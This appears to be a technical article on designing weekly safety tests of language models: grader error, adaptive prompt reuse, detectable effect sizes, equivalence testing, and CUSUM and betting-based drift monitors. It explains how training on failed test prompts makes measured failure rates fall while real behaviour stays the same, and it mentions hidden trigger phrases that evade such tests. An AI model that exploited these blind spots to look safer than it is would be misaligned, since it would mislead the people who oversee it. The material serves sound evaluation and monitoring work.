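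Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing the measurements evenly over one or more whole weeks, at least daily and ideally every hour. Choosing the times at random also prevents the schedule from matching a regular cycle in the results. The tester could divide the 500 prompts at random into ten groups of 50 and the week into ten equal periods, then send each group at a random time within its period. This requires no extra prompts. The prompts should be divided at random because if all the questions about weapons were sent on Sunday, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the day.

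Random times seem safer for a series meant to represent what users get. A fixed time may be reasonable if the tester cares only about changes, because a stable rhythm raises every batch equally and cancels when the tester subtracts one batch from another, as the difficulty of reused prompts does. But the result then applies only to Monday mornings, and a change in the rhythm would look like a change in the model.

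### Mistakes that the grader repeats

Batches also share any consistent error in the grading. Suppose the grader misses 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the true failure rate is 4%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.01 × 96%, or 4.16%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true rate rises to 6%, the measured rate rises to 5.74%, so a 2-point increase is measured as 1.58 points. In general, the measured change is the true change multiplied by the difference between the share of unsafe answers the grader catches and the share of safe answers it flags, which here is 0.79.

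More batches won't reduce this error, and none of the checks above can detect it, because it is the same every week. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a system for large-scale testing, lists known biases of language models as graders. They tend to prefer longer answers, the first of two answers and their own writing. A bias like the first might make the failure rate move when an update has only changed how much the model writes. Hand-grading a random sample of answers, including some that the grader marked safe, gives an estimate of both kinds of mistake. (Replacing the grader causes separate problems, which a later section covers.)

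### Fixing failures and testing again

The remaining form of dependence arises when developers train the model on the failures a batch finds. Suppose the weekly batch finds 20 failures and the developer trains the model to refuse those 20 requests, without changing its behaviour on anything else. In the earlier example, about 38 of the 500 prompts are borderline and fail 52% of the time. After the fix, 18 borderline prompts remain, and about 10 of them fail in the next batch. If the developer repeats this every week, the measured failure rate falls from 4% to 1.9%, then 0.9%, then 0.4%, while the population rate stays at about 4%.

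Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the prompts. If a developer tests ten equally safe versions on the same 500 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures, its measured failure rate will be about 1 percentage point too low on average. Running that version again would correct this error. But if the versions differ in which prompts they fail on, the chosen version may keep its advantage on those 500 prompts without being safer on others.

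Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when each new model depends on results from the same data that will test it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such dependence is normal for deployed models, because people and tools respond to earlier answers. Methods that assume the order of the results doesn't matter are then hard to justify. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, warned of the same danger for internal benchmarks that companies use repeatedly to decide on product improvements.

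Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a holdout, a set kept back for checking, can inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a predictor, which scored over 63% on the holdout.

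### Limiting what developers learn

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. Developers can study the training set freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. For each quantity they ask about, such as a version's failure rate, it does the following:

1. It computes the value on both sets.
2. If the two values are within a threshold (4 percentage points in the experiment) plus a little random noise, it returns the training value. The developers learn only that the two sets roughly agree.
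3. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. Hardt explains that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly with the square of its size.

The guarantee requires far too many prompts for a weekly safety test. Checking 52 weekly rates to within one percentage point takes about 70,000 prompts, and the constants in the formula, left out here, increase that number. The 4-point threshold would also miss most of the changes that matter when the failure rate is 4%.

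The reasoning behind a second method in the same paper is easier to apply. If the feedback to developers can take only N different values, it can raise the chance of a misleading result by a factor of at most N. A list of which 20 prompts failed out of 500 can take more than 10³⁵ values, but a count of failures can take only 501, and a report of whether the test raised an alarm can take only two. If the tester retires the prompts after the second alarm, a year of weekly tests has 1,379 possible alarm histories. Keeping the worst-case chance of a false alarm in a given week at 5% would therefore require an alarm threshold about four standard errors above the normal rate.

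Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed this idea for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Under their method, REUSE, the system learns only whether each modification was accepted. Later rounds require stronger evidence, so that the chance of ever accepting a false improvement stays below a limit such as 5%. In a 200-round test on classifying forest cover, methods without error control accepted false improvements in up to 20.7% of cases, while REUSE accepted none and reached nearly the same final performance. A simpler correction that ignored adaptive reuse also accepted none, but it made much less progress with the smaller test set of 2,000 examples. The experiment therefore supports REUSE's way of dividing up its error allowance more than it supports the need to control adaptive reuse.

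REUSE would be very strict if applied to the weekly batch. By its formula for the smallest improvement it can reliably detect, a new version tested in the tenth round on 500 prompts would have to lower the 4% failure rate by about 3.7 points.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and actual reuse is often less harmful. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks tend to stay useful for longer than the theory suggests, and cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting. Competition entrants normally see a score and not the test questions, so this is some reassurance to a developer who sees only the weekly failure rate, but it doesn't apply to one who reads the failed prompts and trains on them.

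### Sealed prompts

The simplest protection is a set of prompts that the developers never see. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which offers this as a service (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit private datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests itself, so that developers can't train on the data, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The service started with three tests and results from a single model.

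NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so this is not yet a safety evaluation. NIST also warns that results on these tasks won't necessarily carry over to new ones. Sealing the data doesn't completely prevent adaptive reuse, since a developer can still submit many versions and choose between them by their published scores.

A safety tester can do something similar by dividing one bank of prompts at random into an open set and a sealed set. Developers see the full results for the open set, but for the sealed set they learn only the failure rate or whether it raised an alarm. If the two failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the developers have probably been fixing the model's responses to particular prompts instead of its underlying behaviour. In the example above, with 500 prompts in each set, the open rate would be 1.9% after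 one round of fixes and the sealed rate still about 4%. That gap is about two standard errors, and it would grow to more than three after a second round.

Public trackers have a harder time keeping prompts sealed. When they test a model through a provider's API, they send the prompts to the provider's servers, so the provider could keep a copy of each one from its first use. The trackers then have to run the model on other hardware, as NIST does, draw prompts they haven't sent before from a bank, or rely on an agreement that the provider won't store the prompts or train on them.

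## How small a change a series can detect

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a design detects with a stated probability, here 80%. A tester can calculate it before running any batches, and it is often larger than the changes that matter.

### Why the answer is 2.8 standard errors

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a change significant when the measured change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured change falls short of the threshold half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. That gives

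$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

The change between two weekly batches of 500 has a standard error of 1.24 points with fresh prompts and 0.88 with reused ones, so the minimum detectable changes are 3.5 and 2.5 points. A rise from 4% to 6% is below both. One comparison of two fresh batches will detect it about one time in three, and reusing the prompts raises that to just over half. (These figures are for one planned comparison. A tester who checks every week needs a stricter threshold.)

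The 3.5-point figure also slightly understates how large a rise in the failure rate must be to be detected, and a rise is what worries safety testers most. The variance of a yes/no grade grows with the failure rate, so a rise is noisier than a fall. Allowing for this, two fresh batches can detect a fall of about 2.8 points but only a rise of about 4.2.

A batch effect limits how small a change can be detected between two single batches, however many prompts they contain. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and is independent from week to week, the minimum detectable change is at least 2 points.

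### Rare failures

For fresh prompts, the number of independent answers needed in each batch to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is

$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

When failures are rare, the number needed to detect a doubling is roughly 23.5 divided by the starting rate.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Independent answers per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | about 550 |
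| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

At 500 fresh prompts a week, detecting the change in the third row takes 47 weeks of data before the change and 47 after it. Public test sets are too small to detect even the change in the second row. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. The eight sets in that study have 250 to 2,100 prompts each, which gives them a 15% to 59% chance of detecting such a fall, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

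Failure rates in ordinary use can be far lower than 1%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports how often ChatGPT's answers broke various content rules. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 63 per 100,000 answers for harassment and 3.7 for self-harm. The rate of hateful answers rose from 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. By the formula above, detecting that rise reliably would take about 100,000 answers from each model. Detecting the fall in self-harm failures, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, would take about 4 million from each.

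### What zero failures prove

If the true failure rate is p, a batch of 500 independent answers contains no failures with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of answers.

The value of a clean run, one with no failures, depends on the failure rate that concerns the tester. Kaur compares pairs of failure rates for a clean run of 520 prompts. Such a run is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of producing a clean run.

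The bound also assumes independent answers. Suppose the 500 answers come from 25 scenarios, as in Gray Swan's tracker, with 20 runs each, and that each scenario either always passes or always fails. The tester then has only 25 independent results, so the 95% bound on the share of failing scenarios is about 11%, and running each scenario 100 times wouldn't lower it.

Most real scenarios are somewhere in between. For grouped prompts, Kaur recommends modelling the failure probabilities with a beta distribution. If the correlation within scenarios is 0.2, this gives a bound of about 1.6%. Putting the effective sample size of 104 into the simple formula gives 2.8%, which is too cautious under that model.

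The choice of unit can change a bound considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false positives in a check of 20 components, which gives a bound of 13.9%. Counting the same results as 54 finer units gives 5.4%, but the paper reports that figure only as descriptive and bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

With 500 fresh prompts each week, thirteen weeks without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.05%. Reusing the same 500 prompts leaves the bound at 0.6% if each prompt always passes or always fails. After one batch with no failures, the next batch needs at least six failures to show a rise at the 5% level. If the failure rate hasn't changed, each failure is equally likely to fall in either batch, so five failures would all fall in the same batch about 6% of the time, and six would about 3% of the time.

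### Prompts, answers, overlap and windows

The table compares ways to allocate 500, 1,000 or 2,000 answers on each side of a comparison. The last column assumes the uneven update described earlier, in which the prompts' failure probabilities before and after the update have a correlation of only 0.5. All figures are for the population rate and ignore batch effects.

| Answers per side | Design | Detectable change, even update (points) | Detectable change, uneven update (points) |
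|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Fresh prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 500 | Same 500 prompts | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | Fresh prompts | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Same 500 prompts, two answers each | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | Same 1,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | Same 500 prompts, every week for four weeks | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 prompts over four weeks, repeated over the next four | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Reusing prompts across batches is the easiest way to detect smaller changes, since it needs no extra answers. But it makes the long-run average less precise, and the reused prompts can leak or become outdated. More prompts help in every case, though they take work to write.

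Extra answers to the same prompts are a poor substitute for more prompts if updates are uneven. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points (about 12.9 to 6.8 after correcting the error in his variance). Ten times the answers cuts the figure by a bit less than half, while ten times the questions would cut it by more than two-thirds.

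In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design with the same budget that added more questions first, then different wordings once the questions ran out. Repetition can reveal more failures, however. Broadwater and Broadwater saw Qwen fail on twice as many prompts with 150 answers per prompt as with five.

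A tester can also collect extra answers only on the prompts whose results vary most. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a two-step version, in which the tester asks every question a few times to estimate how much its results vary, then divides the remaining answers among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations. In the running example, about 38 borderline prompts produce all the answer variance. Asking all 500 prompts once and collecting another 500 answers on those 38 would lower the detectable change on the fixed set to about 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for asking everything twice. The tester has to average each prompt's answers first, so that every prompt still counts once. This precision applies only to prompts that were already failing. If an update makes the model fail on prompts it used to pass, the test has only one answer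 for each of them.

Longer windows don't increase weekly spending, but they delay the result and make short faults harder to detect. A long baseline avoids most of the delay. Comparing this week's fresh batch with the average of the previous twelve, instead of with last week's alone, lowers the minimum detectable change from 3.5 points to 2.6. This requires a steady failure rate over those twelve weeks, because otherwise the baseline is out of date.

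### Graded scores

Pass/fail grading loses information. Suppose a judge scores how harmful each answer is, the scores follow a bell curve, and the worst 4% count as failures. If an update shifts the whole curve so that 6% now fail, detecting the shift takes about 410 answers per batch using the average score and about 1,860 using the failure rate.

Real safety scores rarely follow a bell curve. Most answers are plain refusals with the lowest possible score, so the gain will usually be smaller. The average can also move for the wrong reason, for example because harmless answers include a little more background detail. If an update makes a few answers much worse and leaves the rest unchanged, the average may hardly move. It seems sensible to track both measures and decide in advance which one triggers action.

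Using more judges can also reduce error, but mainly in the average score itself rather than in changes between batches. On 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score. Using three judges and three prompt wordings roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. If a series uses the same judge throughout, the judge's error is much the same in every batch, so most of it cancels when the tester measures a change.

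### Harder prompts and failures in use

Harder prompts improve sensitivity the most because they raise the failure rate. Detecting a 50% increase takes about 1,860 fresh prompts per batch if the rate rises from 4% to 6%, but about 290 if it rises from 20% to 30%. Kaur points out that a stricter judge has a similar effect, because it raises the rate by counting borderline answers as failures.

The drawback is that failures on hard prompts may not track failures in use. Williams and colleagues could check this because OpenAI has data on both. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real user requests that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared them with a simpler method, which replays a random sample of ordinary conversations and has the new model write the next answer. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of failure in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases.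 The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and the replayed conversations did so in 12.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the test predicted no change. The other three are more worrying. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. The comparison covers only thirteen cases. Hard prompts and replay disagreed on five of them, and replay was right each time. If the two were equally accurate, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

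Replay has less statistical power than testing with hard prompts. Williams and colleagues calculated that about 700,000 sampled answers would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 answers. Outside testers also lack the conversations to replay. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

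Weighting can bring a test somewhat closer to real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting the failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in practice. The weighted rate is less precise, however. If 500 prompts are split evenly over ten categories and one category accounts for half of real use, the weighted rate is only about as precise as an unweighted rate from 180 prompts, and the minimum detectable change with fresh prompts rises from 3.5 to 5.8 points.

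### Showing that nothing has changed

Suppose 20 of 500 answers fail one week and 24 of 500 new answers fail the next. The difference of 0.8 percentage points isn't significant, but its 95% range runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.3. The data are compatible with no change and with a failure rate that has nearly doubled. A small enough test will never find a significant change, so a tester who wants to claim stability has to show that any change is smaller than some stated amount.

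An equivalence test does this in three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, state a margin, the largest change that would not matter.
2. Calculate the 90% range for the change.
3. Conclude that the rates are equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

The procedure uses a 90% range because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall that large. The true change can't be both a rise and a fall, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

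If nothing has changed, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors to give an 80% chance of passing. This is the sum of 1.64 for the 90% range and 1.28 for chance variation in either direction. Two weekly batches can therefore establish stability only to within about 2.6 points with reused prompts and 3.6 points with fresh ones. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,300 reused prompts.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked whether 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original met this standard, and none had stated a margin in advance. In one of his experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths questions, but on 17.7% of the questions only one of them was right. He calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. His formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28, so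 that number gives a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%, which takes about 3,780 questions.

Many safety testers care only about ruling out a rise. They need just one of the two tests, so the right value is 0.84, and the smallest workable margin for the weekly batch with reused prompts falls to 2.2 points.

The equivalence margin has to come from a judgement about harm. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found all 12 models it tested equivalent across the two languages, although four of them showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin may be fine for puzzles, but in a safety test with a 4% failure rate, a rise of 4.8 points would more than double the number of unsafe answers. Choosing the margin afterwards, as the smallest one the data satisfy, does not replace that judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge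 Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins but presents them only as limits on how large an effect could be.

In a series, testers should also compare each batch with a fixed baseline. If they show only that each week's rate is within 1 point of the previous week's, the rate could rise by several points over a quarter without failing a test.

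## Raising an alarm while testing continues

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. That figure is for a single test, and a weekly series involves 52 of them a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a Python library for monitoring AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t independent tests at level α as

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^t$$

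For 52 tests at 5%, this is 93%.

### Fifty-two looks a year

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. They aren't if the tester compares every weekly batch with the same baseline, because an unlucky baseline affects all the comparisons. If the baseline is the same size as the weekly batches, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, whether or not the tester reuses the prompts. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year then falls from 93% to about 63%.

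False alarms still average 2.6 a year, but most baselines produce few or none. A baseline that happens to be two standard errors too low gives every later week a 22% chance of a false alarm.

Dividing the 5% by the number of tests requires knowing that number, and many series have no planned end. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried two ways of dividing an allowance over an unlimited number of looks. If the allowance halves at each look, the tenth look gets only 0.005%. If it shrinks with the square of the number of looks, the tenth gets 0.03%. Both corrections control false alarms, but they lose power because they don't account for successive looks sharing most of their data.

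Repeating an ordinary test without correcting for the repetition can cause many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated streams of graded answers in which nothing changed, and ran an ordinary test on a rolling window after every new observation. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test based on betting, explained below, did so in 3%.

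### Judging each batch separately

A Shewhart chart applies the same threshold to every batch, as in the earlier rule of raising an alarm at 33 or more failures in 500. The average time between false alarms is the chart's average run length, which for this rule is about 253 weeks, or nearly five years. The gaps vary a lot, and the chance of a false alarm in a given year is about 19%.

Repeating a suspicious batch reduces false alarms and improves detection with little extra testing. Suppose the tester runs a second batch whenever the first has 29 or more failures, and raises the alarm only if the second does too. False alarms then occur about once in 20 years, compared with once in five under the single threshold of 33. If the failure rate rises to 8%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is 95% instead of 89%. For a rise to 6%, it is 36% instead of 31%. If the model hasn't changed, this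 rule requires one or two extra batches a year. The second batch should run on a different day, in case conditions on the provider's servers caused the first result.

### The CUSUM chart

A Shewhart chart ignores evidence from earlier batches, so several slightly bad weeks in a row may never set it off. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. The version for pass/fail data compares two hypotheses, here a normal rate of 4% and a raised rate of 8%, and gives each answer a score equal to the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the raised rate:

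$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.08}{0.04} = 0.693 \qquad \text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.92}{0.96} = -0.043$$

After each answer, the tester adds its score to the running sum B and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$B_t = \max(0,\; B_{t-1} + \text{score}_t)$$

One failure raises the sum from 0 to 0.693, and 17 passes then bring it back to zero. The sum tends to fall when the failure rate is below 5.8% and to rise when it is above. With a threshold of 7.2, either 11 failures in a row or 20 failures within 176 answers would raise an alarm.

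The floor at zero keeps the chart sensitive. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, so resetting it to zero loses nothing useful. Without the floor, the sum would fall by about 6.6 in a typical week at a 4% failure rate, or about 341 in a year. If the failure rate then rose to 8%, the sum would rise by about 8.1 a week and take 42 weeks to return to zero.

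Reynolds and Stoumbos published a simple approximation for the run lengths of this chart in 1999. For threshold h and these two rates, it gives

$$\text{answers between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{h'} - h' - 1}{0.0131} \qquad \text{answers to detect 8\%} \approx \frac{h' - 1}{0.0163}$$

where h′ is h + 0.23, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. A threshold of 7.2 gives about 128,000 answers between false alarms, which is nearly five years of weekly batches, and a delay of about 390 answers after a rise to 8%.

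Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only about 60 answers to the delay.

The table compares three charts that each give a false alarm about once in five years. The columns show the average number of answers needed to detect a rise to 5%, 6% or 8%.

| Chart | 5% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 33 failures in a batch | 7,500 | 1,600 | 560 |
| CUSUM designed for 8%, threshold 7.2 | 7,200 | 1,400 | 390 |
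| CUSUM designed for 6%, threshold 6.1 | 4,000 | 1,150 | 440 |

The CUSUM designed for 6% seems the best choice. It detects a large rise nearly as quickly as the other CUSUM and a small rise almost twice as quickly. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, made a similar choice for an electronic part in the US nuclear weapons complex. The normal defect rate was 0.5% and the chart had to detect a rate of 5%, but he tuned it to detect rates of 1% or 2% sooner. On past data, the chart flagged four failures within 61 parts, a problem that did not persist.

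These figures count answers, but a tester who grades 500 at once sees the result only at the end of the batch. If the rate rises to 8%, the CUSUM designed for that rate would raise the alarm in the first week about three times in four, compared with nine in ten for the Shewhart chart. A CUSUM is most useful for smaller rises or small daily batches.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart also uses earlier results. Each week's value might be 20% of the new failure rate plus 80% of last week's value, so older batches gradually count for less. With these weights, the average's standard error settles at 0.29 points, a third of a single batch's. If the failure rate rises from 4% to 6%, the average is expected to rise by 0.4 points after one week, 0.72 after two and 0.98 after three. It typically passes an alarm limit set three standard errors above normal in the third week. The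 chart is easier to read than a CUSUM because it shows a failure rate.

### Where a CUSUM goes wrong

The chart assumes that the tester knows the normal failure rate. A single batch could easily give an estimate of 4% when the true rate is 5%, since that is an error of only about one standard error. With that estimate, the CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 8% will give a false alarm about every 7,200 answers, or 14 weeks, instead of every five years. Estimating the normal rate therefore takes many more answers than one weekly batch provides.

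The order of the answers also affects the sum. If the tester sorts the prompts by topic and most of the usual 20 failures come from 176 consecutive prompts about weapons, the sum can reach 7.2 in a normal week. Shuffling the prompts before each run prevents this.

Correlation between neighbouring answers has a similar effect. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds considered a process with a 1% failure rate. One chart averaged about 29,200 observations between false alarms when the observations were independent. The average fell to 18,500 when the correlation between consecutive observations was 0.05, and to 7,000 when it was 0.2. A Shewhart chart was about as badly affected. They designed a CUSUM that allows for the correlation, but the tester has to estimate the correlation first.

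### Testing by betting

The chance that a CUSUM has given a false alarm approaches 100% as it keeps running, whatever its average run length. A regulator who will use an alarm to accuse a developer of changing a certified model may want a limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, which testing by betting provides.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 4% or lower. Each failure doubles the money and each pass multiplies it by 0.958. If the rate is exactly 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958, or about 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler loses on average. The gambler's money, or wealth, is an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines as a quantity whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, no matter what rule decides when to stop.

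Ville's inequality says that such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching $20 and would hold more than $1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. In general,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

A tester can therefore check the wealth after every answer, forever, and stop whenever it reaches 20.

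At a failure rate of 8%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 200 answers if the bets start when the rate rises. If they started a year earlier, the gambler has almost nothing left by then and needs most of another year to recover. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is a CUSUM without its floor. The floor resets the wealth to $1 whenever it falls below that, which keeps the CUSUM sensitive to a later rise but removes the lifetime guarantee on false alarms.

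Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a compromise that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any test does. If each test has a lifetime false alarm chance of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. With a new test every week and a wealth threshold of 260, false alarms are at least five years apart on average.

Li also compared the betting test with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, after calibrating Page–Hinkley on 60 streams without a change. The simulated change was a switch to a slightly more lenient grading model. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83% of runs on the two datasets, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. A CUSUM designed for a shift of that size might have done better than Page–Hinkley.

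### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to the question of whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. Their test needs access to both versions and a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1. It works as follows:

1. Send a batch of prompts to both versions and score the answers.
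2. Pass each score through a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier batches, whose output always lies between −½ and ½.
3. For each prompt, multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \varphi(\text{baseline score}) - \varphi(\text{current score})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

4. If the wealth has reached 20, report a change.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the data so far and continue with the next batch.

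The network learns which scores have become more or less common, and the bets are based on those changes. Because the network is fixed before each batch arrives, the bets can't gain on average if both versions produce the same distribution of scores.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The test measures this difference as the largest gap any allowed network could produce between its average outputs for the two versions. If that gap is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is less than e^ε, so the wealth still doesn't grow on average. For pass/fail grades, the gap is at most the difference between the two failure rates. With ε = 0.01, the tester would therefore accept a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 5%.

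With pass/fail grades and no tolerance, only prompts on which the two versions got different grades change the wealth. In the earlier example, 15 prompts went from safe to unsafe and 5 went the other way, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 4%. The best possible bet, chosen with hindsight, would win 50% on each of the 15 and lose 50% on each of the 5, turning $1 into $13.70. That falls short of the $20 needed for an alarm, because a test that allows repeated looks requires stronger evidence. A second week with the same split would bring the wealth to $187.

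### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and scored the answers with a standard classifier. They created changed versions by training each model on 50,000 unsafe answers and saving ten checkpoints.

The test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, with no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100. It needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered checkpoints. Results for the other two models were similar.

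When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. With 24 runs per model, this means at most one false alarm each, and a test with a true false alarm rate of 10% would do as well on any one model about 29% of the time. A further experiment gave better evidence that the rate is low. It compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself and produced two false alarms in 240 runs.

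They also repeated an ordinary two-sample test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) after every batch of 25. It gave four false alarms in 72 runs and the betting test gave one, a gap too small to prove much. The gap is probably small partly because both versions answered the same prompts, which makes the two sets of scores more alike than the ordinary test assumes.

Choosing the tolerance, ε, is harder than running the test. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the measured distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test then detected changes in toxicity in all five versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. But their distance estimates kept growing as they added data, because a better-trained network can detect more differences. A tolerance measured on a few thousand answers therefore depends on the amount of data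 as well as on the two models.

The test also isn't designed for rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain.

### Does the guarantee survive a weekly series?

Richter and colleagues' proof assumes that prompts are independent draws and that each batch is independent of earlier ones. A weekly safety series often violates these assumptions, and the effect depends on exactly how the tester defines "no change" (the null hypothesis).

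**The same prompts with fresh answers.** If the null hypothesis is that both versions behave identically on every prompt, the guarantee holds. Any difference between their scores is then pure chance, whichever prompts the tester uses. It also holds for the weaker hypothesis that the two versions have the same distribution of scores over these 500 prompts as a whole, even if they differ on individual ones. Let dᵢ be the average of φ(baseline score) − φ(current score) on prompt i. With ε at zero, the average multiplier for the batch is

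$$\prod_i (1 + d_i) \le e^{\sum_i d_i} = 1$$

because the differences add up to zero. This requires the network to stay fixed within a batch and the answers to be independent of one another.

The guarantee fails if the null hypothesis is about the wider population of prompts. An uneven update can leave the population rate at 4% and still move the rate on these 500 prompts by a typical 0.62 points. Because that difference would persist from week to week, well-chosen bets would reach $20 in about 18 weeks. The alarm would be false for the population, even though the rate on the fixed set had changed.

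**Saved baseline answers.** A tester might collect the baseline answers once and compare every later batch with them, to save money or because the provider has withdrawn the old version. This breaks the guarantee even if the model is identical on every prompt. Suppose the baseline run had 17 failures when 20 was normal for those prompts. Every later week will tend to have three more failures than the baseline, and the wealth will reach $20 after about 12 weeks of well-chosen bets. The test is in effect comparing the current model with one particular set of answers, which it will almost never match. The published algorithm avoids this by querying both versions for every prompt.

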